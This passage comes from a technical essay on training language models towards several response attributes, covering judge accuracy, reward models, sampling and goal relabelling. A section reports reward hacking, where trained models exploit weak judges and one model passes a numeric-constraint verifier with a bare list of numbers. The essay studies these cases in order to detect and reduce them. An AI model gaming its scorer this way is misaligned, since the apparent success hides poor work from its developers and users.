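3. *Vary it alone.* For each pair of attributes, count how many sampled responses have both, only one, or neither. If hardly any are long and clear, try to produce some, by asking the model for them or by editing existing responses. If nobody can change one attribute without changing the other, they should be a single goal.

"Under 80 words" passes the checks easily. "Polite" may need a few rounds to pass the second check, and "clear" will often have trouble with the third until someone collects long examples. "Helpful" tends to fail the second check because people mean different things by it, and the third because it overlaps with nearly every other attribute. It can still count towards an overall score, but for use in a goal, it is better split into several narrower attributes, such as "answers the question in the first sentence".

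## Scoring each attribute of a response

After choosing the attributes, a developer needs to check each one on thousands of sampled responses. Human raters are too slow and expensive for this, so developers mostly use automatic scorers. Relabelling requires determining whether a response has an attribute, but some of the most common scorers can only rank one response above another.

### Verifiers, judge models and reward models

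A verifier is a program that checks a response by rule. It can count words, look for a keyword or test whether a list has five items. It takes very little compute and always returns the same result for the same text, so it is the best choice for length, format and anything else that a rule can fully express. It can also check correctness for maths problems with a known answer.

A judge model is a language model prompted with the response, a description of an attribute and a request for a verdict. It suits attributes that people recognise but can't easily turn into a rule, such as tone or coherence. Adding another attribute takes only another sentence of description. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses programs to check simple constraints and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge constraints that depend on meaning or on business and legal rules. On a sample of the constraints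 given to GPT-4o-mini, its agreement with human experts was 0.82.

A trained reward model makes most sense for qualities that vary by degree, such as how helpful or well written an answer is, when there are many human judgements but nobody can describe the quality precisely. The meaning of its score depends on whether those judgements were comparisons or ratings.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to a paper of 1929. The model gives every item a positive strength $\gamma$, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

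$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B}.$$

A response with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. If the score $r$ is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes the formula given earlier, the logistic function of the score difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big).$$

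Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. If the network puts the winner 2 points ahead, this loss is 0.13. If it puts the winner 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't determine what score is good enough. Statisticians usually fix the constant by convention, for example by making all scores sum to zero, but such a convention is unrelated to whether a response is good.

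The problem is slightly worse for language models because raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss. A poem and a tax explanation that both score 2 may not be equally good. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the related point that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. The loss does nothing to keep the constants from drifting far apart, but in practice what the network learns from one prompt also affects its scores on others, which probably limits the drift.

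The model also can't represent ties, and it assumes all items fit on one scale. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce a cycle like rock–paper–scissors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that longer responses tend to score higher.

### Adding a pass mark

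A Bradley–Terry score needs extra information before it can serve as a pass-or-fail test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer that turns each score $r$ into a probability. In the simplest version, people mark a few hundred responses as pass or fail, and the developer fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, so that $\sigma(a r + b)$ matches the share that passed. The pass mark is the score at which this probability reaches 50%, or 90% for a stricter test. One pair of numbers works only if the hidden constants are similar across prompts.

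Another solution is to change the question that raters answer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let them reject every response on offer, and give this "reject all" option a score of 0. The score of a response is then

$$R(x, y) = \log P(\text{choose } y) - \log P(\text{reject all}),$$

so it is positive if raters choose the response more often than they reject everything. Suppose raters choose A 50% of the time, B 20% of the time and neither 30% of the time. A's score is $\log(0.5/0.3) = 0.51$ and B's is $\log(0.2/0.3) = -0.41$. A passes and B fails, and the gap between them is the same as it would be without the third option.

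Rho and Lee warn against balancing the data before training, even if rejections are much rarer or more common than choices, because balancing moves the zero point. If a developer threw away half of the rejections in the example, B's score would rise to $\log(0.2/0.15) = 0.29$ and B would pass.

Rho and Lee tested the score on best-of-N sampling, where a system writes several responses and returns the one with the highest score. With ordinary best-of-N, the number of unacceptable responses returned more than doubled as the number of samples rose from 1 to 32. Returning a response only if it cleared a calibrated threshold reduced these failures by 70%. The threshold marks overall acceptability, which is too broad for most goals, but a question such as "Which response is more polite, or is neither polite?" could extend the method to a single attribute.

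### Separate ratings and rubrics

Ratings avoid the missing pass mark altogether. A multi-attribute reward model has one output $r_k$ for each attribute $k$, and its training minimises the distance to the raters' scores $s_k$:

$$\sum_k \big(r_k(x, y) - s_k\big)^2.$$

Each output now keeps the raters' scale, because adding a constant to it would make its predictions wrong. If the raters scored politeness from 0 to 4, a developer can count 3 and above as polite. The drawback is that somebody has to rate every attribute. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reduces the need for ratings by training a comparison score and attribute scores on one shared network. It finds that the ratings make the comparison score harder to exploit, and that the comparisons let the attribute scores perform competitively even with limited rating data.

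A rubric or checklist replaces the fixed list of attributes with criteria for a particular prompt. For a question about a child's fever, these might include "gives a temperature at which to call a doctor" and "does not recommend aspirin". A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and training normally uses the weighted share of criteria met. Relabelling can use the individual verdicts, since each criterion the response met is a candidate for the new goal.

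### Reward models with goals inside them

A standard reward model scores only the finished response, so it learns little about where a bad one went wrong. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) uses ideas from goal-conditioned learning to train the reward model's internal representations to predict whether an unfinished response is heading towards a good outcome.

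The method uses ordinary comparisons. At every token, the network computes a list of numbers, $h$, that represents the text so far. Training picks two random positions in the winning response and treats the later one, $h_j^w$, as a goal that the earlier one, $h_i^w$, was heading for. It also picks a position $h_m^w$ in the winning response and a position $h_n^l$ in the losing one, and treats the latter as a goal to avoid. It then maximises

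$$\log \sigma\big(f(h_i^w, h_j^w)\big) + \log\Big(1 - \sigma\big(f(h_m^w, h_n^l)\big)\Big),$$

where $f$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Training combines this contrastive objective with the usual Bradley–Terry one. Taking goals from later in the same sequence resembles the "future" strategy of Hindsight Experience Replay. The goals here are points in the network's internal space, though, and nobody could type one into a prompt.

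For maths, Nath and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one. It rose by about 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.09 on MATH, whose training problems they had used, and by an average of 0.04 on five other benchmarks. On the Helpful-Harmless dataset, accuracy at predicting the raters' choice rose from 68.2% to 70.5%. A maths model trained by reinforcement learning with the new reward model was on average 1.7 points more accurate than one trained with the standard reward model.

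The similarity to a goal can also reveal mistakes in unfinished work. In an example from Nath and colleagues at Scale AI, it turned negative as soon as a program mistakenly multiplied the price of a dozen doughnuts by 12. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, $f$ has a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to it would change the training objective. Nath and colleagues also sampled 50 solutions per problem on MATH and took a majority vote. Dropping solutions with negative similarity before the vote raised accuracy from 55.6% to 59.6%, although it removed 65.6% of the solutions, including some correct ones.

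They also steered a Llama 3 model towards a goal built by averaging 20 example responses. GPT-4 rated its answers above a baseline's in 54.8% of comparisons on helpfulness and 60.8% on complexity. All 20 examples had high ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can control these attributes separately.

### How accurate judge models are

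Relabelling depends on judging each attribute separately, but few benchmarks test how well judge models do this. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh et al., 2026) contains 653 constraints from 141 instructions. A small model wrote the responses, and people labelled each constraint as met, partly met or not met. Judge models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human labels on 77% to 86% of constraints.

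These figures are less impressive than they look, because 555 of the 653 constraints were met. A judge that always answered "met" would be right 85% of the time, more often than most of the judges were. The judges did beat this strategy on macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally, but the best score was 0.64 out of 1. Partly met constraints were by far the hardest, and judges called them "met" more often than "partly met". A relabelling algorithm that used these verdicts would therefore often name goals that the response had only partly achieved, though models newer than these, which date from early 2026 or before, may do better.

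Judges are also inconsistent. When Lee and colleagues asked the same question five times with some randomness in the output, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 3% of constraints and Llama 3.2 3B on 35%. Letting a model reason first improved macro-F1 for every model they tested both ways, but it made several less consistent, with Haiku's rate of changed verdicts rising from 3% to 14%.

Small judges have difficulty assessing correctness. *VERA* (2026) reports a training method for judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters. On a benchmark where the task is to pick which of two answers is objectively correct, they were right 57% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They did better, at 65% and 70%, when the task was to pick the response that followed an instruction over one with misleading surface appeal.

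For relabelling, the two kinds of error have different costs. A false "not met" leaves an attribute out of the new goal, which wastes some information. A false "met" puts an untrue claim into it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both errors for candidate judges on rubrics for medical and scientific questions, using the majority vote of three frontier models as the reference. The percentages are shares of all verdicts:

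| Judge | Medical: false "met" | Medical: false "not met" | Science: false "met" | Science: false "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B almost never misses a criterion that a response meets, but only because it marks nearly every criterion as met. If 37.1% of all its medical verdicts are a false "met", then at least 37.1% of its "met" verdicts are false, which makes it too unreliable for naming goals. The three reference models also make mistakes, but they agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with each other.

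A developer can estimate both error rates for a new judge with fairly little effort. *SEQUOR* (2026) describes a test in which strong models write one answer that satisfies a constraint and another that deliberately violates it, and candidate judges have to tell which is which. Deliberate violations are probably more obvious than the near misses a model produces in training, so a judge's score on such a test is best treated as an upper limit on its accuracy in training.

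### How errors add up in a label

Suppose 60% of responses have an attribute, and the judge is right 90% of the time whether or not it is present. Out of 100 responses:

- 60 have the attribute, and the judge marks 54 of them as "met".
- 40 lack it, and the judge wrongly marks 4 of them as "met".

The judge marked 58 responses as "met" and was right about 54 of them, so about 93% of its "met" verdicts are correct. This is slightly better than its overall accuracy because the attribute is common. If only 10 responses in 100 had the attribute, the judge would mark 9 of them as "met" along with 9 of the other 90, and half of its "met" verdicts would be wrong. The judge therefore needs to be much more accurate for rare attributes, where relabelling would be especially useful.

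A relabelled goal usually names several attributes, and one false claim makes the whole description false. If four attributes are each correct with probability 0.931, like the first one, and errors are independent, the whole label is true with probability $0.931^4 \approx 0.75$. With ten attributes, this falls to about 0.49. For four of Qwen3-30B-A3B's medical verdicts, the same calculation from the table gives at most about 0.15.

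In practice, a judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. A confident tone might lead a judge to wrongly credit a response with accuracy, clarity and completeness. Errors would then cluster in fewer labels, so more labels would be entirely correct, but the rest would contain several false claims each.

An easy remedy is to use shorter labels, since a goal needn't list everything that a response achieved. Another is to count an attribute as met only when two judges agree that it is. If their errors were independent, these joint judgements would be correct 99% of the time in the example, and a label with four attributes would be entirely correct 97% of the time. However, the two judges would both recognise only 81% of the attributes that are present. Requiring agreement would help much less if the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

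### When the model learns to exploit the scorer

So far the error rates have been fixed, but training changes the responses, and it can change them in ways that make the scorer less accurate. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias towards features such as length or flattery, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The noise averages out over many responses, but the bias doesn't. If a judge tends to call apologetic responses polite, some rude but apologetic responses will get a high reward. Reinforcement learning makes them more probable, the next batch contains more of them, and the judge's error rate rises even though the judge hasn't changed. This is reward hacking, or over-optimisation.

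Mahmoud and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three of a group of frontier models. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

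On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gains, while its training reward continued to rise. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, but larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

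The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, credited something the response never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the precise claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that a second judge would often share the first one's errors. The mistakes also suggest splitting compound criteria, so that "names the drug and gives the dose" becomes two attributes.

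With a stronger judge, the model exploited the judge's mistakes less, but this didn't fix the flaws in the rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, the trained model's answers were preferred on 85.8% of prompts by frontier models applying the rubric. Without the rubric, the frontier models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, and under 9% went to accuracy or to leaving things out, so the model could raise its score by adding more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more negative criteria but haven't tested this.

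One way to tell when to stop training takes little compute. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program then measures how much less probable the same answers would have been without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of when quality peaked according to the frontier models.

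Even a verifier that never makes a mistake can be exploited. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, describe a request for an explanation that had to include exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Without the constraint, it wrote an explanation that judge models rated 9.33 out of 10. Across five small-model setups, training on verifier rewards alone raised the share of constraints met on the IFBench benchmark from 27% to 45%, while average answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. A developer who trains on format and length should therefore also score whether the response answers the question.

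Yoon and colleagues propose a way to do this without a judge. Their method, CALIF, measures the probability that the model, before training, assigns to a response when the prompt contains the request without the constraints. For example, a bare list of numbers is an improbable answer to a request for an explanation. CALIF compares this probability with those of two responses from the original model, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. A new response whose probability lies between the two gets a small bonus on top of the verifier's reward. A response less probable than both gets no bonus. A response more probable than the one to the request alone gets no reward at all, because rewarding probability without a ceiling led the model to repeat phrases.

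With CALIF, average quality stayed at 4.59. The share of constraints met rose to only 35%, so protecting quality meant losing more than half of the gain in constraint following.

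## Sampling responses from a very large action space

Once the scorers are ready, a developer can start sampling responses. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write $100{,}000^{200} = 10^{1000}$ different strings of 200 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

### How pretraining narrows the search

Sampling works because pretraining puts nearly all the probability on a few tokens at each step. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this narrowing with the branching factor,

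$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over responses and $N$ is their length in tokens. A model that chose evenly among three tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 3, however large its vocabulary.

In tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3, base models (pretrained only) had branching factors roughly two to five times as high as the versions trained further as assistants. At the start of a response, the gap could be as large as 12 for a base model against 1.2 for the assistant version. If the factor stayed at 1.2 for 200 tokens, the model would in effect be choosing among $1.2^{200} \approx 7 \times 10^{15}$ responses, about six times the number of rows in the 50-bit problem that Hindsight Experience Replay solved. This comparison is rough because the factor varies with the task and the position in the text, and the measurements left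 out the least likely tokens at each step.

Exploration for a language model means varying among plausible responses, such as a list instead of a paragraph. Variety is harder to get than sensible text. Yang and colleagues found that changing the sampling settings has little effect on assistant models, because few plausible next tokens are left to include or exclude. Inserting unexpected context again raised the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens. Asking for a rare combination of attributes in the prompt will therefore probably work better than adding randomness.

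Some researchers have narrowed the space further by restricting which tokens the model can choose. *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch* (2021) trained an agent without pretraining it, using a separate pretrained model to limit its choice of words at each step. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) named the number of actions as a suspected core cause of unstable training, so its algorithm masked all but the most probable tokens under a slightly older copy of the policy.

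Masks are still useful for enforcing format. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break a given grammar. This can guarantee valid JSON, so training can focus on attributes that no grammar can express. The survey also covers methods that replace tokens with a small set of learned actions, but researchers have tested these only at moderate scale. In a chess study, *VAM* (2026) instead lists the allowed moves in the prompt and penalises the model for choosing any other.

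### How often a group contains a full success

Suppose a prompt has five constraints, and the model meets each one 60% of the time, independently of the others. A response then meets all five with probability $0.6^5 \approx 7.8\%$. Two common algorithms, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) and RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), sample a group of responses to the same prompt and compare their rewards. In RLOO with a group of six, the advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the average of the other five:

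$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

If the reward requires a response to meet every constraint and exactly one response in the group does, that response has an advantage of 1 and each of the others has −0.2, even one that missed a single constraint. If none does, all six advantages are 0 and the reward provides no signal, which happens in $(1 - 0.6^5)^6 \approx 62\%$ of groups. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but that can't create a signal when all the rewards are equal.

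Larger groups help up to a point. A group of 29 responses has a 90% chance of containing at least one full success. If the prompt had ten such constraints, the group would need 380 responses for the same chance.

About 99% of responses to the five-constraint prompt ($1 - 0.4^5$) meet at least one constraint, and the average response meets three. Nearly every group therefore contains partial successes that relabelling can use.

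Correlation between the constraints can change these figures completely, even if the model still meets each one 60% of the time on average:

| How the constraints relate | Responses that meet all five | Groups of six with no full success | Responses that meet at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7.8% | 62% | 99% |
| The model meets all or none | 60% | 0.4% | 60% |
| The model always meets exactly three | 0% | 100% | 100% |
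| Half the prompts are easy (90% per constraint), half are hard (30%) | 30% | 50% | 92% |

If responses tend to meet all the constraints or none, ordinary reinforcement learning has plenty of full successes to learn from and relabelling adds little. If the constraints conflict, as "explain every step" and "under 50 words" do, full successes may never appear, even when partial ones are common. The mixed case, with some easy prompts and some hard ones, is probably the most realistic. Its average is 50%, but only 0.5% of groups lack a full success on the easy prompts, compared with 99% on the hard ones. Developers should therefore measure success separately for each prompt.

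Tests with real instructions show some of this interference. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested all 231 pairs from a set of instructions on three commercial models and set aside 15 that were logically impossible, such as valid JSON with markdown headers. About 12% of the rest failed far more often than the success rates of the individual instructions would predict, although the printed confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6% suggests a somewhat lower share. The number of instructions still matters a lot. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), ten models performed steadily worse as instructions were added, and a regression on the number of instructions alone predicted their performance with an error of about 10%.

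### One token or one response as the action

Treating each token as an action lets different parts of a response get different amounts of credit. If a polite 70-word answer breaks a rule in its last sentence, training could in principle discourage that sentence and leave the opening alone. To do this, PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of an unfinished response. A token gets a positive advantage if the critic's estimate is higher after it than before.

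Treating the whole response as one action removes the need for a critic. Lambert describes the usual implementation, which computes one advantage per response and copies it to every token. As a result, if one sentence in a response breaks a rule, a polite opening in the same response gets the same penalty.

The whole-response approach is much simpler to run. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) note that PPO can require four models in memory at once: the model being trained, the original model used to calculate the penalty, the reward model and the critic. RLOO drops the critic, and a developer who scores responses with a verifier can drop the reward model as well. However, RLOO needs several responses to every prompt.

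Ahmadian and colleagues found that a basic policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate on summaries and on helpful and harmless dialogue. RLOO also beat PPO. PPO's $\lambda$ setting controls how much it relies on the critic's estimates of unfinished text. Reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, where the observed final reward replaces those estimates and the critic supplies only a baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that critics exist to reduce noise in the updates, and that noise is not a serious problem for a pretrained model because it already puts most of its probability on a few tokens.

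Later work suggests that poor critics are part of the explanation. *VinePPO* (2024) found that PPO's critic often failed to distinguish promising reasoning steps from unproductive ones. It replaced the critic's estimates with the average result of completing each partial solution several times, which worked better than PPO but required a lot of extra sampling. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed model would go on to solve a maths problem. The larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply between random seeds.

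Shan and colleagues suggest that a single pass through a network may be too little computation for this prediction. Their critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the size and recent success rate of the model in training, because the value of an unfinished solution depends on which model will finish it. Across six maths benchmarks, training with this critic eventually did better than training with a standard critic or no critic. However, the method requires two extra training stages, and the critic has to generate text for every part of every response.

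An intermediate option is to treat short segments of text as actions. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), segments worked better than whole responses, but single tokens and full sentences generally did not. Assigning credit to smaller units therefore does not always improve results.

The best unit for training on several attributes probably depends on the attribute, because a forbidden word sits in one place but length and tone belong to the whole response. Relabelling also deals with part of the credit problem. If the 70-word answer is relabelled as a success at "be polite and use under 80 words", its opening no longer gets a penalty, and nobody has to find out which sentence broke the rule. However, the faulty sentence gets the same credit as the rest.

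### Value functions that take a goal

The robotics algorithm used a value function that took the goal as an input, and trained it off-policy on relabelled steps. Doing the same for text would require estimating the value of each possible next token under each possible goal. The maximum in the Q-learning update makes this harder, because among 100,000 tokens some will have high estimated values only because of estimation error. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) develops a token-level method for ordinary training with human feedback, using the penalty for moving away from the original model. Most current training does not estimate token values.

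A group of six responses provides a baseline for the goal in the original prompt. When a developer relabels a response with a new goal, the model has not sampled any responses for that goal to provide a baseline. The developer can score the same six responses under the new goal, although the model wrote them for a different prompt. A goal-conditioned value function could supply the baseline directly.

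The idea has worked for language agents whose actions are much larger than single tokens. *Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) trains a value function $Q(s,a,g)$, where $s$ is a summary of the interaction so far, $a$ is a short description of the agent's plan, and $g$ is a possible future state. The inputs are embeddings of all three, so the value function can be a small network with two hidden layers. The goals are random later states from the same recorded run, as in the "future" strategy of Hindsight Experience Replay. The network uses both failed and successful runs to learn how likely a plan is to lead to a given outcome.

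Before the agent acts, GPT-4 proposes a plan and generates two good and two bad possible outcomes. The value function estimates the probability of each, and GPT-4 can then revise the plan. In one example, the initial plan was to tell a sceptical donor about a charity's achievements. The value function estimated a 0.58 probability that the donor would remain unconvinced, so GPT-4 revised the plan to offer financial reports instead.

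| Method | Shopping tasks solved | Avalon games won | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with ordinary reasoning prompts | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| Value function without goals | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
| Best competing method on each task | 48% | 42% | $0.78 |
| Value function with goals | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |

Avalon is a game of hidden roles, and GPT-3.5 simulated the donors. With 100 test runs per task, the lead over the best competitor in Avalon could easily be due to chance, and some competitors used weaker models. The comparison with and without goals is more convincing, because both versions used GPT-4 and the gap is large on all three tasks. It shows that goals made the feedback more useful to GPT-4, which Hong and colleagues never trained. It doesn't test whether a goal-conditioned critic would help to train a model on attributes such as tone and length. Each task also needed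 its own value function.

### Behaviour that never appears in the samples

If a model never writes in verse, no truthful label will contain "in verse", so relabelling can't teach it to do so. Since a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, "never" in practice means too rarely to sample. If a behaviour appears once in a million responses, a training run with 500,000 samples has a 61% chance of missing it.

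Better exploration does not fully remove this limit. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that any algorithm that interacts with a model by sampling from it has a minimum running time that depends on how well the original model covers good responses. Developers can get around the limit by adding demonstrations or prompts that make the desired behaviour more likely.

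A model might still combine attributes that it has only seen separately. If it has learned "polite" from long answers and "under 80 words" from blunt ones, it may be able to write a short, polite answer. The closest evidence comes from supervised training. *Seen to Unseen* (2023) tested dialogue models on combinations of an emotion and a type of speech act. For CTRL, a method that puts control codes in the input, emotion accuracy fell from 71.3% on seen combinations to 67.3% on unseen ones, and speech act accuracy fell from 43.2% to 33.5%. The paper's own method lost less than half a percentage point on either, so the gap depends heavily on how the model learns the attributes.

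Results on reasoning are less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on two separate maths skills produced strong gains on each, but the gains mostly did not carry over to problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-part problems in supervised training learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. A model that knew the same individual steps but had seen no examples that combined them did not improve.

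Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*. They taught a small model to recall facts about invented people and, separately, to read new facts from its prompt. Reinforcement learning on questions that required both skills then brought large gains, including on types of relation absent from the training questions. A model that had learned directly from combined questions gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning. But the model taught the skills separately answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly before reinforcement learning began, so there were correct answers to reward. This may explain part of the disagreement with "Select and Improve".

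Attributes such as "polite" and "under 80 words" should be easier to combine than steps of a calculation, because neither needs the other's result. Even so, it seems wise to keep prompts with several constraints in the training data alongside the relabelled ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) found that training on pairs of joined maths problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on joined triples from 46% to 74%, so training on some combinations can help with larger ones.

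### Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can do?

Greater reliability would be very useful for format and tone, because a model that meets all five constraints in 7.8% of its responses can already meet them but does so too rarely. For correctness, it matters more whether training can also produce solutions that the original model could not.

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that trained models score higher than their base models at $k = 1$, but lower once $k$ reaches the hundreds. Smaller tests gave similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the original model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 school maths problems in a set that the model had otherwise solved only after training.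 *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's response could bring it close to its trained counterpart.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their starting points on maths and physics. Where the original model often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from how often the model finished in time. Where it had enough tokens, the gain came from answering correctly more often. Problems that the original model finished eight times and got wrong every time added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Eight wrong answers are weak evidence that a problem was out of reach, so even this figure may be too high. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and the result held for 3.5% of them.

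Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary training stalls because the hardest problems produce no successes to reward, and that a curriculum can extend this range. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could search for information. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained agent solved five that the original had missed in 64 attempts, and failed on one that the original had solved.

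This is weak evidence on its own. The same agent gained three maths problems and lost three, although maths was not part of the training, so a few changes in either direction are expected. The comparison with supervised training on the same 200 questions is stronger evidence. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine search questions that the supervised agent could not, and failed only one that the supervised agent solved. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better use of the retrieved information, through strategies the original model already had.

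## Writing goals in text and naming what a failed attempt achieved

Relabelling can only use attributes that appear in the sampled responses and can be described in words. The original prompt has to state a goal that the model can follow. If a response misses that goal, a person or a program has to write a new one that the response does meet.

### Four ways to write a goal

Suppose a shop wants a model to answer a customer who has asked for a refund too late. The shop could put its wishes into the prompt in at least four formats:

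| Format | Example | What it lets the shop set |
|---|---|---|
| List of constraints | "Under 80 words. Apologise once. State the 30-day limit." | Which requirements apply |
| Numeric scores | "Politeness 4 out of 4, detail 1 out of 4" | How much of each attribute to aim for |
| Preference weights | "Politeness 0.7, brevity 0.3" | What to give up if attributes conflict |
| Free description | "Be kind about it, but don't waste her time." | Anything that words can express |

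A list of constraints is the easiest format to check, and a developer can relabel a failed attempt by deleting the constraints that the response didn't meet. The main difficulty is that twenty possible constraints make over a million different lists, so nearly every long list will be new to the model. The dialogue tests mentioned earlier suggest that how well a model handles new combinations depends heavily on the training method.

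Numeric scores let a user ask for a degree of something, and they give every response an accurate label. A 200-word reply to a request for "under 80 words" can be relabelled as a success at "200 words". Requests outside the training range are harder to handle. If the scale stops at 4, a politeness of 6 has no defined meaning. A request for 2,000 words has a clear meaning, but if the longest sampled reply had 400 words, relabelling has given the model no examples of it. A combination of scores can also be outside the training range even when each score is within it. If no sampled reply scored 4 on both detail and brevity, a request for both is about as unfamiliar to the model as one for 2,000 words.

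Preference weights specify how to trade off conflicting goals, which lists and scores do not. They are poorly suited to relabelling because they describe a choice between responses, not a property of one response. To relabel a response, a developer could look for weights under which it would have been the best in its group. Suppose three replies score (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9) on politeness and brevity. If the weights sum to 1, the balanced reply has the highest weighted total when politeness has a weight between 0.43 and 0.57. A fourth reply with (0.5, 0.5) would get no label, because the balanced reply has a higher total under any weights.

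Free description covers everything else, including attributes that nobody listed in advance. This format may generalize best to new wording, because a pretrained model already treats "keep it brief" and "don't waste her time" as similar requests. It is also the hardest to score, because a judge model has to interpret the description. None of the experiments below compares two of these formats on the same task, so the case for each still rests mostly on argument.

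### One outcome meets many goals

When a robot arm puts a cube on a table, its joints and gripper also end up in some exact position. If the algorithm uses the complete final state as the new goal, the robot has to reproduce all of that, although only the cube matters. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, treat the final state instead as proof that the robot can reach every set of states that contains it. They write such a goal set as

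$$\mathcal{G}(g,q) = \{\, s' : q \odot s' = q \odot g \,\}.$$

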